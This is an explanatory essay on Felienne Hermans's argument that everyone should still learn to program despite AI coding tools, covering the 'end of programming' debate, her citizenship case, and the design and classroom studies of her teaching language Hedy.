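# Felienne Hermans on why people should still learn to program in an AI era

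## What claim is Hermans answering?

Felienne Hermans is a Dutch professor of Computer Science Education at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam. For years she has argued that everyone should learn to program, including the large majority who will never do it for a living. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, she has had to defend that position against the objection that schools have little reason to spend scarce hours teaching children to program now that machines can write software from a request in plain English or Dutch.

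Hermans began programming as a teenager, for friends, her mother and her high school's computer club. In *Felienne Hermans on human-centred education in the age of AI*, a VU Amsterdam interview, she recalls that the human side motivated her: finding a solution for someone, dealing with their feedback, and improving the program. In her doctoral research on spreadsheets, she repurposed software engineering methods to help the people who use them, according to her VU Amsterdam staff profile. In *AI Made Me Doubt Everything About Programming* (2026), DDD Europe's account of her talk at its software conference, she remembers hearing repeatedly from others in the field that spreadsheets are "not real programming".

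After her thesis, she moved into programming education and started teaching children. Those lessons led to Hedy, a free, open-source teaching language that adds syntax (the rules for how code must be written, such as where quotation marks and brackets go) level by level until the learner is writing Python. She also wrote *The Programmer's Brain*, a book on how people learn and teach programming. According to her profile, she has worked at OSB, a secondary school in Amsterdam, since May 2025.

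### The case that programming is over

The best-known early statement of the claim is "The End of Programming", an essay by Matt Welsh published in early 2023 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Welsh, a former Harvard professor of computer science, was then running an AI startup. *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*, a later news piece in the same magazine, summarizes his view that writing programs is headed for extinction and that people will train AI systems to do what programs do now.

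In the slides for a talk that May, *Large language models and the end of programming*, Welsh (2023) argues that computer science has always been about translating ideas into programs that humans write, maintain and understand. Welsh says that humans are bad at all of this and that fifty years of better programming languages and tools have not helped. He concludes that the work should go to generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, and in particular to large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and code and include the models ChatGPT uses.

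Welsh also compared the cost of code written by an engineer with that of code written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. He estimated that a software engineer costs about $312,000 a year with benefits, or $1,200 per working day, and checks in perhaps 100 lines of code a day. He calculated that GPT-3 could produce the same output for 12 cents, though his inputs actually multiply out to two cents, which strengthens his argument. The comparison is weak because counting lines leaves out everything an engineer does before and after typing them. Welsh himself still imagined two humans on the future software team, a product manager and someone to review the code.

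Politicians and executives soon picked up the idea. In July 2023 Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition in Britain, dismissed the fashion "that every kid should be a coder" because AI would "blow that future away". The computer scientist Peyton Jones (2023) rebutted him in *Why we must (still) teach our children to code*. Jensen Huang's remarks at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024 spread the furthest. Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips behind the AI boom. According to Nvidia's blog, he rejected the standard advice that young people should study computer science, saying, "It is our job to create computing technologies that nobody has to program". He added that everybody in the world is now a programmer. Thubron, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's message to kids*, reports that he suggested fields such as biology, education, manufacturing and farming instead.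 Within weeks Hahn (2024), in *You Think AI Will Render Coding Redundant?*, responded to the unease this had caused among students and parents in Singapore.

Amjad Masad, the head of the coding platform Replit, put it more bluntly in a March 2025 post: "I no longer think you should learn to code." The post had well over 4.5 million views, according to the blog essay *Learn to code, ignore AI, then use AI to code even better* (2025). In September 2026, Huang also questioned whether basic mathematics will stay crucial, according to The News International's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang sparks debate over basic math skills* (2026).

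All these men except Starmer sell, or sold at the time, something that benefits from the prediction, which is a reason to check the claim but not to think it false. The evidence for it is also much better now than when Welsh wrote. His example was GitHub Copilot, which completed code as the programmer typed. Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced* describes the tools that replaced it. They read a written request, work across many files, run the program, read the error messages, write tests, fix what failed and repeat this until the software works. An LLM that works this way, over many steps and with little human help, is called a coding agent. As of late 2026, coding agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

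In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for making software by prompting an LLM without looking at the code it writes. According to Communications of the ACM, he said the trick was to "forget that the code even exists" and admitted that the result grew beyond his usual comprehension.

### Three different claims

"You no longer need to learn to code" can mean at least three things, and they need different answers.

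The claim can mean that programming jobs will vanish. Welsh's calculation is an argument for this, as was the announcement by Salesforce's chief executive in early 2025 that the company planned to hire no engineers that year. This forecast about the labour market may well come true, at least in part. But schools teach history to children who will never work as historians, so even a correct forecast would not settle what belongs in a general education.

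The claim can also mean that beginners no longer need syntax, because they can say what they want in ordinary language. Hermans partly agrees with her opponents here. The page for her book *Vierkante ogen* (Hermans, 2026) lists an earlier podcast appearance about why programming languages are needlessly difficult, and her talk at DDD Europe attacked a culture that rewards complexity. Welsh makes the same complaint, and in his slides he mocks one language after another that was supposed to make programming easier. But he would hand programming over to a machine, while Hermans built a language that makes it less difficult.

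Other defenders of coding lessons place more value on the difficulty. Arie van Deursen, professor of software engineering at TU Delft, told the university's news site Delta that students must be able to code by themselves before they can work properly with an AI assistant. His claim is about the order of learning, and it would hold only as long as working with the assistant requires a programmer's knowledge.

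The most radical claim is that nobody needs to understand code at all. Thorsten Ball, co-founder of a company that makes a coding agent, gives the best current statement of it in *What I believe about the future of software development* (2026). He writes that code review, the practice of having a colleague read new code before it goes live, is already dead. He expects that humans will not find the mistakes in a model's code in any reasonable time, that "humans won’t modify the majority of code", and that most remaining bugs will come from people asking for the wrong thing. Ball therefore removes the human code reviewer, whom Welsh still kept on the team in 2023.

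Many engineers disagree. Ewerlöf (2026) replied a week later in *Coding is NOT solved* that people cannot hand their understanding over to AI, and that nobody can really own a system they don't understand. Ewerlöf accepts that reading the code is unnecessary in some cases, such as prototypes and software that people make only for themselves.

Ball is describing professionals, though, and he thinks the craft of building software will matter more than ever. To conclude from his account that children need not learn to program, one must also assume that the point of learning to program is to produce software. Welsh and Huang seem to assume this, but Hermans rejects it.

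### How others have replied

The usual replies accept it, at least in part. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the advice against learning to code "some of the worst career advice ever given" in his letter in its newsletter, The Batch (2025). He quotes the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon, who predicted in the 1960s that the programming occupation was more likely to become extinct than all-powerful. In *Learn the Language of Software*, the same letter on its own page, Ng points out that programmers were moving from punchcards to keyboards at the time. Programming got easier, which made it a better time to start, and he expects the same now.

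Ng gives a good example of a bad forecast, but it proves less than he wants, because people still wrote the programs after each earlier step and don't have to when a coding agent writes them. The history also isn't enough to decide between Ng and Welsh, who looks at much the same events, from FORTRAN in 1957 onwards, and concludes that making programming easier for humans was a dead end.

Like Ng, the publisher Tim O'Reilly argues that every wave of automation ended with more programmers than before. Quoted in a Communications of the ACM article, he adds that the tools help most when people already know a lot. The same article reports trials that fit poorly with his second claim. Among about 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, those with access to Copilot completed over 25% more tasks. Less experienced developers gained most, with increases of 27% to 39%, compared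 with 8% to 13% for senior staff. The trials tested autocomplete, so they provide little evidence about agents either way.

The fullest reply comes from the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British charity that promotes computing education. Colligan, Griffiths and Cucuiat (2025), in *Why kids still need to learn to code*, give five arguments:

- The world will still need skilled human programmers, to direct AI systems and to judge what they produce.
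- Writing code is the most effective known way to become one.
- Cheaper software will create more demand for people who can program. They cite US projections of 18% growth in software development jobs between 2023 and 2033, and 36% in data science.
- Coding is a form of literacy that gives young people some agency in a world full of software.
- If fewer children learn it, the power to shape technology will end up with an even smaller and less representative group.

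The first three depend on demand for skilled programmers, and they have become outdated fastest. Colligan and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that AI could generate code but had not automated programming, which they took to include testing and debugging. Coding agents now do a good deal of both. The employment projections start from 2023, before such agents existed. This doesn't show that demand for programmers will collapse, but uncertain demand is a weak basis for a school subject.

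The last two arguments would hold even if programming jobs collapsed, and they are close to what Hermans says. She says little about careers or productivity and doesn't start her own case there, but she doesn't entirely dismiss the professional argument. In *Why to use LLMs in computer science education?*, she writes that she doesn't hate the idea that students should learn to use LLMs because professionals will.

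### What Hermans has said, and when

Hermans seems never to have made her whole case in one essay. It is spread over two languages and at least five kinds of outlet, and much of it appeared in quick succession around the time of her book in autumn 2026.

- 2021: Hermans wins the Dutch Prize for ICT Research.
- 2023: In a Dutch article for *Java Magazine*, Hermans (2023), in *HEDY Tekstueel programmeren makkelijker en leuker maken*, takes up the question of why schools should teach programming. She calls block languages such as Scratch, in which children click ready-made pieces together, a good start with drawbacks, and presents Hedy as a way into typed code.
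- June 2024: At a symposium she argues that computer science teachers should discuss why, and why not, to use LLMs before they discuss how.
- August 2026: DDD Europe publishes its account of her talk. She questions whether LLMs do what the computer scientist Peter Naur saw as real intellectual work, which includes explaining and defending one's reasoning. She stops short of rejecting AI outright.
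- September 2026: Hermans (2026), in *AI in week 37*, her newsletter, reports the final edits to the book, the last episode in the first season of her podcast *Computer Science, Off Course*, and an English translation of that week's column for the newspaper *de Volkskrant*.
- October 2026: The publisher De Geus brings out *Vierkante ogen* ("Square Eyes") on the 27th. Its main idea, explains Hermans (2026), in *AI in week 43*, is that everyone largely sees the world through the eyes of the programmers who make software, which gives those makers power. She discusses the book in interviews, and NPO Radio 1's *De blik van computerprogrammeurs vormt onze wereld, maar hoe kijken zij eigenlijk?* (2026) covers it on the 31st.
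- 1 November 2026: Hermans (2026), in *AI in week 44*, argues that pupils should learn to stand on their own feet and form their own thoughts before schools expose them to AI. She also links to a short English post of hers on software development in the age of AI.

The VU interview is undated but came after ChatGPT's release. In it, Hermans says she argued for years that everyone should learn to program and understand how algorithms work, and people kept telling her it wasn't necessary. She finds it ironic that everyone now insists that "students need to understand algorithms so they can use AI".

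Hermans does not count this as a win. She wants people to understand the technology "so they can learn to create things themselves", and so that they can judge whether ChatGPT's answers are accurate. The new enthusiasts value understanding because it makes people better users, but that reason weakens as new releases become easier to use. Hermans's point about accuracy also loses some of its force as the answers improve, but her wish for people to be able to make things themselves does not depend on how good the machine is.

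## Why should people who will never be programmers learn to program?

Hermans's main answer is about democracy. After she won the Dutch Prize for ICT Research in January 2021, the newspaper *NRC* asked her what she wanted to achieve. According to Leiden University's summary of the interview, *Programming to understand the world*, she said that every child should learn to program, starting in primary school, because software surrounds us. She called this "part of citizenship".

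The "therefore" skips several steps. Medicines surround us too, and nobody wants every child to learn to make them. Her other interviews and writings supply what is missing, although she doesn't line the pieces up herself. Put together, they give this argument:

1. Software shapes what people see and do.
2. Its makers constantly make choices that are hard to see from outside.
3. Some experience of programming makes those choices visible.
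4. People who can see them can judge a technology, adjust how they use it, or refuse it.

### From cat videos to citizenship

In the newsletter that introduced *Vierkante ogen*, Hermans asks what YouTube should show someone who has watched ten cat videos: ten more, a panda for variety, or a speech by Martin Luther King. Such choices are what the book means by seeing the world through programmers' eyes. The power to make them belongs to the ordinary people who build the software, making small decisions all day, as well as to their bosses. NPO Radio 1 gives music, news and dating as further examples.

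She thinks few people notice the choices. Dutch readers know that *De Telegraaf* and *NRC* are very different newspapers, but they treat software as neutral and beyond anyone's control. She gives an example in *Is Computer Science Made for Dudes?*, an episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe, apparently from mid-2025. She tried to add one and one in the ten most popular programming languages using the numerals of Arabic script, in which a one is a slightly slanted stroke. Every language returned an error, in some cases for an "invalid character". "This is a one for 300 million people," she says. Probably nobody set out to exclude those people, and she thinks the fix would take an hour. But programmers who only ever type a European 1 will never find out that there was a choice to make.

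In her 2023 *Java Magazine* article, Hermans gives only a short explanation of why learning to program would help people notice such things. She says that using software teaches pupils the consumer's side of it, and that pupils who know the basics of programming can contribute more to thinking about what the digital world should look like. Presumably, a child who programs a quiz has to decide what happens when a player types "amsterdam" without the capital, and so learns that every app is full of such decisions. That seems plausible, but a few lessons can only teach a child that somebody made choices, not which choices YouTube made. YouTube doesn't publish the code that ranks its videos, and much of the ranking depends on patterns that the system has learned from viewers' behaviour.

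In a 2023 interview with Marieke Verhoeven for the magazine *Holland Herald*, Hermans explains that apps such as Instagram and TikTok monitor what people do and show them more of the same, which is fine when the subject is cats but more dangerous when it is politics or health. She says people who know how this works can make different choices and decide whether they want a technology at all.

She then admits that she is on Instagram herself and is "a sucker for videos about handicrafts and running". She says her expertise perhaps makes her more conscious of what she consumes, but that it still isn't easy, so she would consider rules such as an age limit for social media. If a professor of computer science finds this hard, a few school lessons won't do much to change how other people use social media.

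Learning to program may help people more as voters. Hermans points out that Instagram could technically tell users to stop after 30 minutes, but it wouldn't be profitable. Citizens who know this won't believe a company that says it can't be done.

Her examples on the CaSE Podcast, from her time at Leiden University, are about citizens too. In one, Amsterdam's city council gets sick of Airbnb and wants to build its own rental app. She wants every citizen to be able to discuss whether that is technically possible and whether it would cost a hundred euros or a million. She also imagines a resident annoyed about parking, who twenty years ago would have written an angry letter. With some programming skills, the resident could download the government's open data and show that 427 cars had parked in a street with only 100 permits.

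Both examples are now dated. A coding agent can count the cars from a typed request. It can also build much of a rental app, so anyone who learned at school how hard software is to make may have a badly outdated idea of the difficulty. The code was probably never the main obstacle to an Amsterdam Airbnb, which would also need hosts, tourists and someone to handle complaints.

Her worry about who decides is more convincing. Like the Raspberry Pi Foundation, she fears that power will stay with a small, unrepresentative group, which she describes as mainly middle-class, middle-aged white men in Silicon Valley.

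### What "literacy" means here

Hermans herself compares programming to reading. On the CaSE Podcast she calls reading and writing an "entry pass to society" that we expect of every child, including a future car mechanic who may not need them much at work. We also accept that some children can read when they start kindergarten while others take until they are ten or eleven. She thinks everyone can learn the basics of a programming language too, some faster than others. When the host asks whether programming is also essential for taking part in society, she says yes. Describing her view as "literacy" is an interpretation, since in these interviews she talks about reading, citizenship and participation.

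The comparison with reading is weaker than it looks. Adults who can't read struggle with a letter from the tax office, while adults who can't program can still use its website. They lose out only when somebody decides how the website should work. That loss is real but less visible, and most programmers have no say in those decisions either.

Hermans asks for only a modest level of knowledge. She told *Holland Herald* that she doesn't know everything about a car but knows enough to drive one, and that her mission will be complete when most people worldwide have a sense of how AI works. The car analogy is odd, because driving lessons teach people to use a car, and children already know how to use a phone. She is more precise on the CaSE Podcast, where she concedes that people don't necessarily need to be able to create a program. But she says they do need to understand how hard it is to create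 one, which is "very, very like knowing how to program".

This concession fits her research, a good part of which is about reading code. She complains that programming courses teach students to write programs but hardly ever to read them. Beginners therefore read code from top to bottom, like a novel. Eye-tracking research has found that experts read it in the order the computer runs it, starting at the main part of the program and jumping to the definition of whatever it calls, though nobody taught them to. Hermans wants teachers to explain such strategies explicitly, as they already do in reading comprehension lessons when they tell pupils to look at the headings first. In *The Programmer's Brain*, Hermans (2021) offers working programmers techniques of this kind.

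Her favourite evidence is a 1992 study of high school students learning the language Pascal. One group wrote programs and then saw an expert's solution. A second group did the same but also got the expert's explanation. The last group wrote nothing and only read expert programs with explanations, but did as well as the second group and better than the first.

This is encouraging for people who will never program for a living, because a reading course sounds much easier to fit into a school week. The two better groups both had explanations, so the explaining may have mattered more than whether students read or wrote. Hermans would like to replicate the study because it is so old, and the podcast's host, Stefan Tilkov, finds most such studies unconvincing because they are so small.

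She has also had children read code aloud. Leiden University's *Felienne Hermans explains why you should talk to your computer*, a notice for one of her lectures, compares this to sounding out words when learning to read, and says it can help children learn programming faster. The idea is that people can hold only perhaps two to six things in mind at once, so a pupil who is still wondering whether a line ends with a colon or a semicolon has no room left to think about the problem. Hermans tells her high school pupils that they should be able to recite a Python loop if she wakes them in the middle of the night.

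In her first study of reading code aloud, with Dutch pupils, the children who read most consistently were also the best programmers. That doesn't show that reading aloud made them better, since good programmers may read more consistently anyway. The study also found, unexpectedly, that some 12-year-olds pronounced the variable "i" the English way next to the word "range" and the Dutch way, as "ee", after "print", which is also a Dutch word. She suspects they hadn't fully grasped that it was the same variable both times. A teacher who only looks at the finished program would probably miss this misunderstanding.

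It's not obvious that a citizen who wants to argue about Airbnb needs to memorize the syntax of a Python loop. Hermans recommends drilling syntax because, she says, beginners who get stuck on it never reach the more interesting ideas. A simpler language, like the one she has built, would be another way past that obstacle.

Another of her reasons, which has little to do with politics, is the joy of making things. On Computer Says Maybe, she talks about a small app she wrote, without an LLM, to practise her Arabic. Nobody else uses it, but it gives her a lot of joy. She sees the same pride in a 12-year-old who has programmed a rainbow-coloured heart, and she doubts that typing "I want a rainbow heart" into an image generator feels similar. Schools teach drawing and music partly for reasons like this. It is a good reason to teach programming too, though it would justify about as many hours as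 drawing gets.

### Does it carry over?

Supporters of programming lessons have often promised that children will also get better at mathematics, logic or problem solving. This is a claim about transfer, which means applying what someone learns in one area to another. Hermans doesn't rely on that promise in these interviews, but her argument also depends on transfer, because a child who has programmed a quiz must be able to use that experience when thinking about YouTube.

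There is a lot of research on the benefits usually promised from learning to program, but it is not very good. De Bruyckere (2026), in *Programmeren en robots in de klas*, discusses a new review of reviews by Sanna Forsström, Melissa Bond and Morten Njå in the journal *Review of Education*. They found 49 research syntheses on programming and robotics in primary and secondary schools, published between 2012 and 2023. Four kinds of benefit came up repeatedly: motivation, skills, learning in science and technology subjects, and collaboration. Some syntheses reported gains well beyond programming, such as in mathematics or reasoning.

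The reviewers then rated two of the 49 syntheses as excellent, seven as high quality, 30 as medium and ten as low. Nearly half of the syntheses had not assessed the quality of the studies they pooled, and two thirds did not report whether their researchers agreed when coding the studies. The studies also differed so much in age group, language, duration and teaching method that Forsström and colleagues could not combine the effects. De Bruyckere, a Belgian education researcher, is sceptical about the wider gains in particular, because he mostly found very limited transfer or none in his own work on the subject.

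So the claim that programming trains the mind in general is a poor basis for a school subject. The bigger problem for Hermans's argument is that this research mostly measured other things, and none of the four benefits involves understanding what a recommendation algorithm does or being able to argue about one. The research doesn't count against her, but it doesn't directly test whether learning to program helps people judge software.

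Some of her own remarks count against that step. If experience of programming were enough to reveal the choices in software, professional programmers would be its best critics, but she thinks they are often rather bad at criticising it. On Computer Says Maybe, she says that computer scientists can prove that an algorithm always works, but that asking whether people like it or whether it causes harm doesn't fit their way of thinking. She partly blames their education. A journalist friend of hers took a programming course and asked why the code needed brackets and quotation marks, and the professor told her not to worry about why. Hermans was struck that she had never asked this herself. She says that programming courses either put off people who ask such questions or narrow their thinking if they stay.

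*Vierkante ogen* has another example of the narrowing. In the Turing Test, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a human or a computer and must work out which it is. Hermans argues that the test popularized the idea in computer science that only output matters, not the thoughts and feelings behind it.

So programming lessons alone won't produce the citizens she wants. Pupils would also have to ask who made a choice and who benefits from it, and a course that drills loops and prints prime numbers doesn't cover those questions. De Bruyckere similarly concludes from the review that a robot in a classroom teaches nothing by itself, and that learning depends on the task, the pupils' prior knowledge and the teacher's guidance.

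### Must critics of software be able to program?

Hermans doesn't think people need to have built an algorithm to contribute to debates about computing. On Computer Says Maybe she complains that when philosophers and sociologists want to talk about computing, computer scientists ask whether they have ever made one. "Well, I don't care," she says. They have new perspectives to add, and having built an algorithm is not "the holy grail of knowledge". She gives the example of Emily Bender, whose contributions to the AI debate people dismiss because she is a linguist. Hermans also cites the historian Nathan Ensmenger, who writes that early computing was unusually open to women because it had no disciplinary boundary yet. Computer science degrees didn't exist, so nobody could turn women away for lacking one.

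This is hard to reconcile with the idea of programming as an "entry pass". Bender's critics have a point if people need programming to take part in discussions about software. But if Bender can take part without it, so can everyone else, and the citizenship argument for teaching it to every child is much weaker.

The two positions fit together only if Hermans gives up the stronger one. Programming then helps with some questions about software but not others. Knowing some programming helps when Instagram says it can't build a stop button, but a linguist is better placed to say whether a chatbot understands anything. In November 2026 Hermans wrote that a good citizen should be able to work out, without AI, whom AI works for and at what price, and neither question requires any code. Podcast listeners also need no code to follow her advice to learn a few characters of a non-Latin script, type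 them into any software they come across, and send its makers a screenshot of what goes wrong.

The weaker version is easier to believe, but lessons in statistics, media or law could also teach children that people make choices when they build software, perhaps in fewer hours. The research that De Bruyckere discusses doesn't settle which subject would work best.

Hermans's complaint about the treatment of Bender suggests that only programming lessons could stop people from being silenced with the question "Have you ever made an algorithm?" The question works because most people have to say no, and everyone could say yes if they had written a few small programs at school.

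## How does Hedy teach, and what has the classroom shown?

Hermans built Hedy because her own lessons were failing. In the 2018/2019 school year she taught programming to 12-year-olds at Lyceum Kralingen, a secondary school in Rotterdam. She writes in *Java Magazine* that children of that age often don't want Scratch any more because they used it in primary school and find it childish, while typed languages such as Python look grown-up and real to them. But to count from 1 to 10 in Python, a child has to type `for i in range(1,11):` and then, on a new indented line, `print(i)`. Forgetting a bracket produces the message "SyntaxError, unexpected EOF".

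In *The Story of Building Hedy* (2024), Hermans describes two failed attempts to get pupils across this gap. She and a colleague started with the Python puzzles she used with university students. The pupils spent their lessons struggling with error messages, and many wanted to quit. One asked why anyone would type `print("Hello world")` when they could type the words in Word. Hermans told VIVES Magazine in 2020 that the pupils who gave up had mostly started with little confidence. At her school, these were girls and children who rarely used a computer at home.

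After the winter break, Hermans went to the other extreme with a new class. She explained every bracket and comma and had the pupils practise them on paper worksheets. These pupils learned more, but they found programming boring and stupid.

Hermans had the idea for Hedy at a seminar in the summer of 2019, during a talk about Racket, a teaching language that is stricter with beginners than with advanced students. She wondered about doing the reverse, with a language that starts out permissive and gradually adds rules. Children learn to write this way, with lower-case letters first and capitals and full stops later. She made the first version that December and launched it in March 2020, as schools were closing for the pandemic.

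### From plain words to Python

Hedy had 13 levels in its first published design and 18 in 2022. It now has 16, according to the teacher's manual, Hedy's *Background information*. A program that asks for a name and repeats it shows how the rules change. At level 1, every line starts with a command and the rest is ordinary text:

```
ask What is your name?
print Your name is answer
```

The word `answer` stands for whatever the user typed. At level 2, pupils choose a name for the place where the program stores the reply, which programmers call a variable:

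```
name is ask What is your name?
print Your name is name
```

This program has a flaw. If Fatima uses it, it prints "Your Fatima is Fatima". Gilsing, Pelay and Hermans (2022), in *Design, implementation and evaluation of the Hedy programming language*, explain why. Hedy translates each program into Python before running it, and at this level it treats any printed word that matches a variable's name as the variable. Quotation marks solve the problem at level 4, because they mark off the text that the computer should print literally:

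```
name is ask 'What is your name?'
print 'Your name is ' name
```

By level 12, pupils have also met choices, sums, loops and simple functions. Then, at level 13, the program becomes valid Python:

```
name = input('What is your name?')
print('Your name is ', name)
```

The small early levels also allow better error messages. Hermans (2020), in *Hedy*, gives the example of a pupil who types `prnt`. Python reports that the name "is not defined", whereas Hedy can suggest `print` because level 1 has only a few commands.

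One of her original design rules was to change only one aspect of a concept at a time. The current level 13 stretches that rule, because it introduces round brackets, colons, a new command for asking questions and several comparison signs together. Pupils also can't use the lists and functions from earlier levels until they learn the Python version. In the 2020 design, colons, round brackets and double equals signs each had their own level.

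But many pupils never need to make this jump. The manual recommends levels 13 to 16 only for classes that want to move on to a language like Python. Other classes can stop at level 12, having learned the basic principles and few of the fussy rules. This suits Hermans's argument about citizenship better than a course that ends in Python, because a future car mechanic has little use for Python's brackets.

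### Lessons and languages

At first, Hermans imagined a child working through Hedy alone, the way she had learned to program. She changed her mind when she watched other teachers use it. One told her that Hedy looked very understandable, then asked, "but how do I use it in the classroom?" Hermans had been explaining concepts at the blackboard and asking pupils to predict what a program would do, but the software included none of that.

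Hedy now comes with slides that can run code, a list of common mistakes for each level, and exercises in which pupils build things like a restaurant's ordering system or a haunted house. Teachers can write their own exercises and close off levels so that a class isn't spread over a dozen of them. On Computer Says Maybe, Hermans contrasts this with Scratch, which has no built-in lesson plans and shows dozens of blocks to a child who may not know what to make. She cites research by Margaret Burnett suggesting that girls and women are more likely to want a clear goal and feedback on reaching it.

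Pupils also gave Hermans the idea of translating the commands when some asked in 2021 why they couldn't program in Dutch. She first thought they could learn English, since most people in the Netherlands speak it. Alaaeddin Swidan, a colleague whose native language is Arabic, later convinced her that English commands cause bigger problems than vocabulary, since children can quickly learn the two dozen or so commands. To print an Arabic sentence with an English command, you have to switch keyboards in the middle of the line, and many people don't enjoy using the language of a country that once ruled theirs. Later, a Turkish-speaking girl in Hermans's class was excited that she could finally show her schoolwork to her mother, who read hardly any Dutch.

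Supporting Arabic took much more technical work than translating a word list. In *Can Programming Languages be Feminist?*, an interview on The Good Robot podcast, Hermans recalls that the code editor was designed for letters of equal width. Arabic letters vary in width, so the cursor jumped around the screen and the team had to replace the editor.

The page *Textual programming for the classroom* on Hedy's website gives the number of languages as 47. Hermans counted 57 in summer 2024 and mentioned English plus 69 others on Computer Says Maybe, so either the project has dropped some or the counts measure different things. In the abstract of an invited talk, Hermans (2024) put the number of users at about 500,000 a month, a figure that is now two years old. It shows that teachers and pupils want something like Hedy, but it doesn't measure how much they learn from it.

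### What the studies found

In a 2020 paper, Hermans analyses the programs people wrote on the site in its first three weeks. She collected 11,133 programs and removed the ready-made examples, which left 9,714 from levels 1 to 7. Of these, 1,363 (14%) produced an error. She reports the rate as 12.2%, apparently because she divided by all 11,133 programs.

She compares this with an earlier study in which even the best students submitted code with syntax errors 50% of the time, and weak students 73%. The gap is large, but the comparison is very rough, as she says. Half of the Hedy programs had two lines or fewer. Nobody knows who wrote them, and some children probably had help from a parent who programs during the lockdown. A low error rate was also almost guaranteed because Hedy has fewer rules to break.

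In 251 programs, people used code from the wrong level, mostly an earlier one. This was the second most common type of error, just behind incomplete code. Programmers had warned Hermans that changing the rules from level to level would frustrate children. She replies that other subjects also change their rules. Children first learn that 5 take away 6 is 0, because you can't hand out cookies you don't have, and only later learn about negative numbers. She accepts the frustration so that children don't have to learn everything at once.

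The first classroom study followed a year later. In *Gradual Programming in Hedy*, Gilsing and Hermans (2021) report on 39 Dutch pupils, aged 11 to 14, who took twelve one-hour online lessons covering levels 1 to 6. Marleen Gilsing taught the lessons, and both researchers analysed the recordings and a survey of five open questions.

Five pupils said they most liked how easy Hedy was to use, and two named the gradual levels. Five found the changing commands difficult, and six struggled to remember commands. Twelve still found learning to program hard. Pupils didn't always see the point of quotation marks. When the teacher showed them the "your Hedy is Hedy" problem, some renamed the variable instead, which also solves it.

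The most useful finding came from asking pupils to read error messages aloud. When they read "You typed ',' but that is not allowed", they skipped the comma, as readers normally do, and concluded that typing itself was forbidden. Hedy's makers would probably never have found this in a log of failed programs.

The study can't show how much the pupils learned, because nobody tested them. It had no comparison group, and 36 of the 39 pupils had programmed before, mostly in Scratch. Hermans wrote later that girls especially liked the step-by-step approach, but the 2021 paper doesn't break the answers down by gender. The 2022 paper reports on the same 39 pupils, so it doesn't count as a second study. In it, Gilsing and colleagues give their impression that pupils struggled less with syntax at level 1 than earlier classes had with Python, but they didn't measure this. They also summarize a separate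 study by Yeni and van der Meulen, in which many children were positive about Hedy but some found it too limiting.

Gilsing and Hermans left a controlled comparison with Python to future work. A two-year experiment with 87 students has since compared groups with and without Hedy, though students were not randomly assigned. Both groups programmed about equally well, and the students who used Hedy appreciated it. The evidence therefore suggests that Hedy makes the start more pleasant, but not that it produces better programmers. None of these studies compares Hedy with learning alongside an AI assistant. They also provide little evidence about the step to Python, since the 2020 paper stops at level 7 and the 2021 paper at level 6.

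### Three tasks in one exercise

Hedy reduces the syntax beginners need. In her June 2024 post about LLMs in computer science education, Hermans argues that courses should also stop hiding the rest of programming behind syntax. She says a typical programming exercise contains three tasks: making a plan, choosing the right concepts, and writing the syntax.

Her example is a standard exercise in which students must find the longest alphabetical substring of a text, meaning the longest stretch of letters that are in alphabetical order. In "amsterdam" the answer is "amst". A student could approach it like this:

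- **Plan:** Go through the word from left to right and compare each letter with the next one. If the next letter comes later in the alphabet, add it to the current stretch. If not, start a new stretch. Always remember the longest one so far.
- **Concepts:** The plan needs a loop to go through the letters, a condition to compare them, and variables for the current stretch and the longest one.
- **Syntax:** The student now has to write all this in Python:

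```
word = 'amsterdam'
current = word[0]
longest = current
i = 0
while i < len(word) - 1:
    if word[i + 1] >= word[i]:
        current = current + word[i + 1]
    else:
        current = word[i + 1]
    if len(current) > len(longest):
        longest = current
    i = i + 1
print(longest)
```

Hermans thinks planning and choosing concepts mainly use working memory, while writing the syntax mainly uses long-term memory. Yet courses mark only the finished code, often with an autograder, a program that usually marks code by running tests on it. A student with a perfect plan who forgets the colon after `else` fails the tests, and so does a student who has no idea where to begin. The autograder doesn't show the teacher which kind of help each student needs.

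She says teachers mark this way because they learned this way, because few know enough educational theory to tell the tasks apart, and because code is easy to check. She complains that teachers insist programming isn't about syntax but explain and test only syntax.

Her alternative is to give students perhaps twenty exercises and ask only for a plan in ordinary language. Students would then turn plans into lists of concepts, then concepts into code, and finally do all three steps together. She suggests marking the plans through multiple choice, or possibly even with an LLM, since the task involves ordinary language.

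This seems sensible, but the tasks are harder to separate than her list suggests. She admits in a footnote that people move back and forth between them. A student may choose a `for` loop, discover while typing that it gives no easy access to the next letter, and switch to `while`. Students have to practise this backtracking too. Splitting programming into small parts may also bore them, as her paper worksheets did in 2019.

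When LLMs appeared, Hermans had some hope that they would end syntax-heavy exercises. Instead, she reports, courses kept the exercises, students handed them to an LLM, and "now they are learning even less". She blames the courses more than the students, because people look for help when a course asks too much of them. She doubts that students would use an LLM if a teacher showed them a few similar examples and then only asked them to explain in words how to find a substring.

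That is probably too optimistic. An LLM can write the plan as easily as the code, and students also use it for homework they could do themselves. Hermans makes a more robust suggestion in *The Story of Building Hedy*, which is that reading exercises and worksheets done on paper in class can still be "guaranteed AI-free". She hopes AI will make teachers more interested in them.

### "You make it too easy"

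Some programmers object to the project. Hermans says on Computer Says Maybe that men come up to her after talks and complain that she makes programming so easy that everyone can do it. She tells them that this is "literally my goal."

She explains this reaction in "A Case for Feminism in Programming Language Design", a 2024 paper with Ari Schlesinger, which argues that computer science values things because they are hard. On the podcast she compares this to glacier research. Researchers study remote glaciers much more than accessible ones, partly, she thinks, because climbing a high mountain earns them bragging rights. In programming, people get more status from C++, which requires close control of the computer's memory, than from Python. She has seen faculty oppose switching introductory courses from C or C++ to Python because students must learn about memory. She doesn't dispute that they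 should, but asks why it has to be in week one.

The same attitude leads people to claim that spreadsheets aren't programming. On The Good Robot, Hermans argues that people who can program don't want "programming" to cover too much, because their status would fall if everyone could do it.

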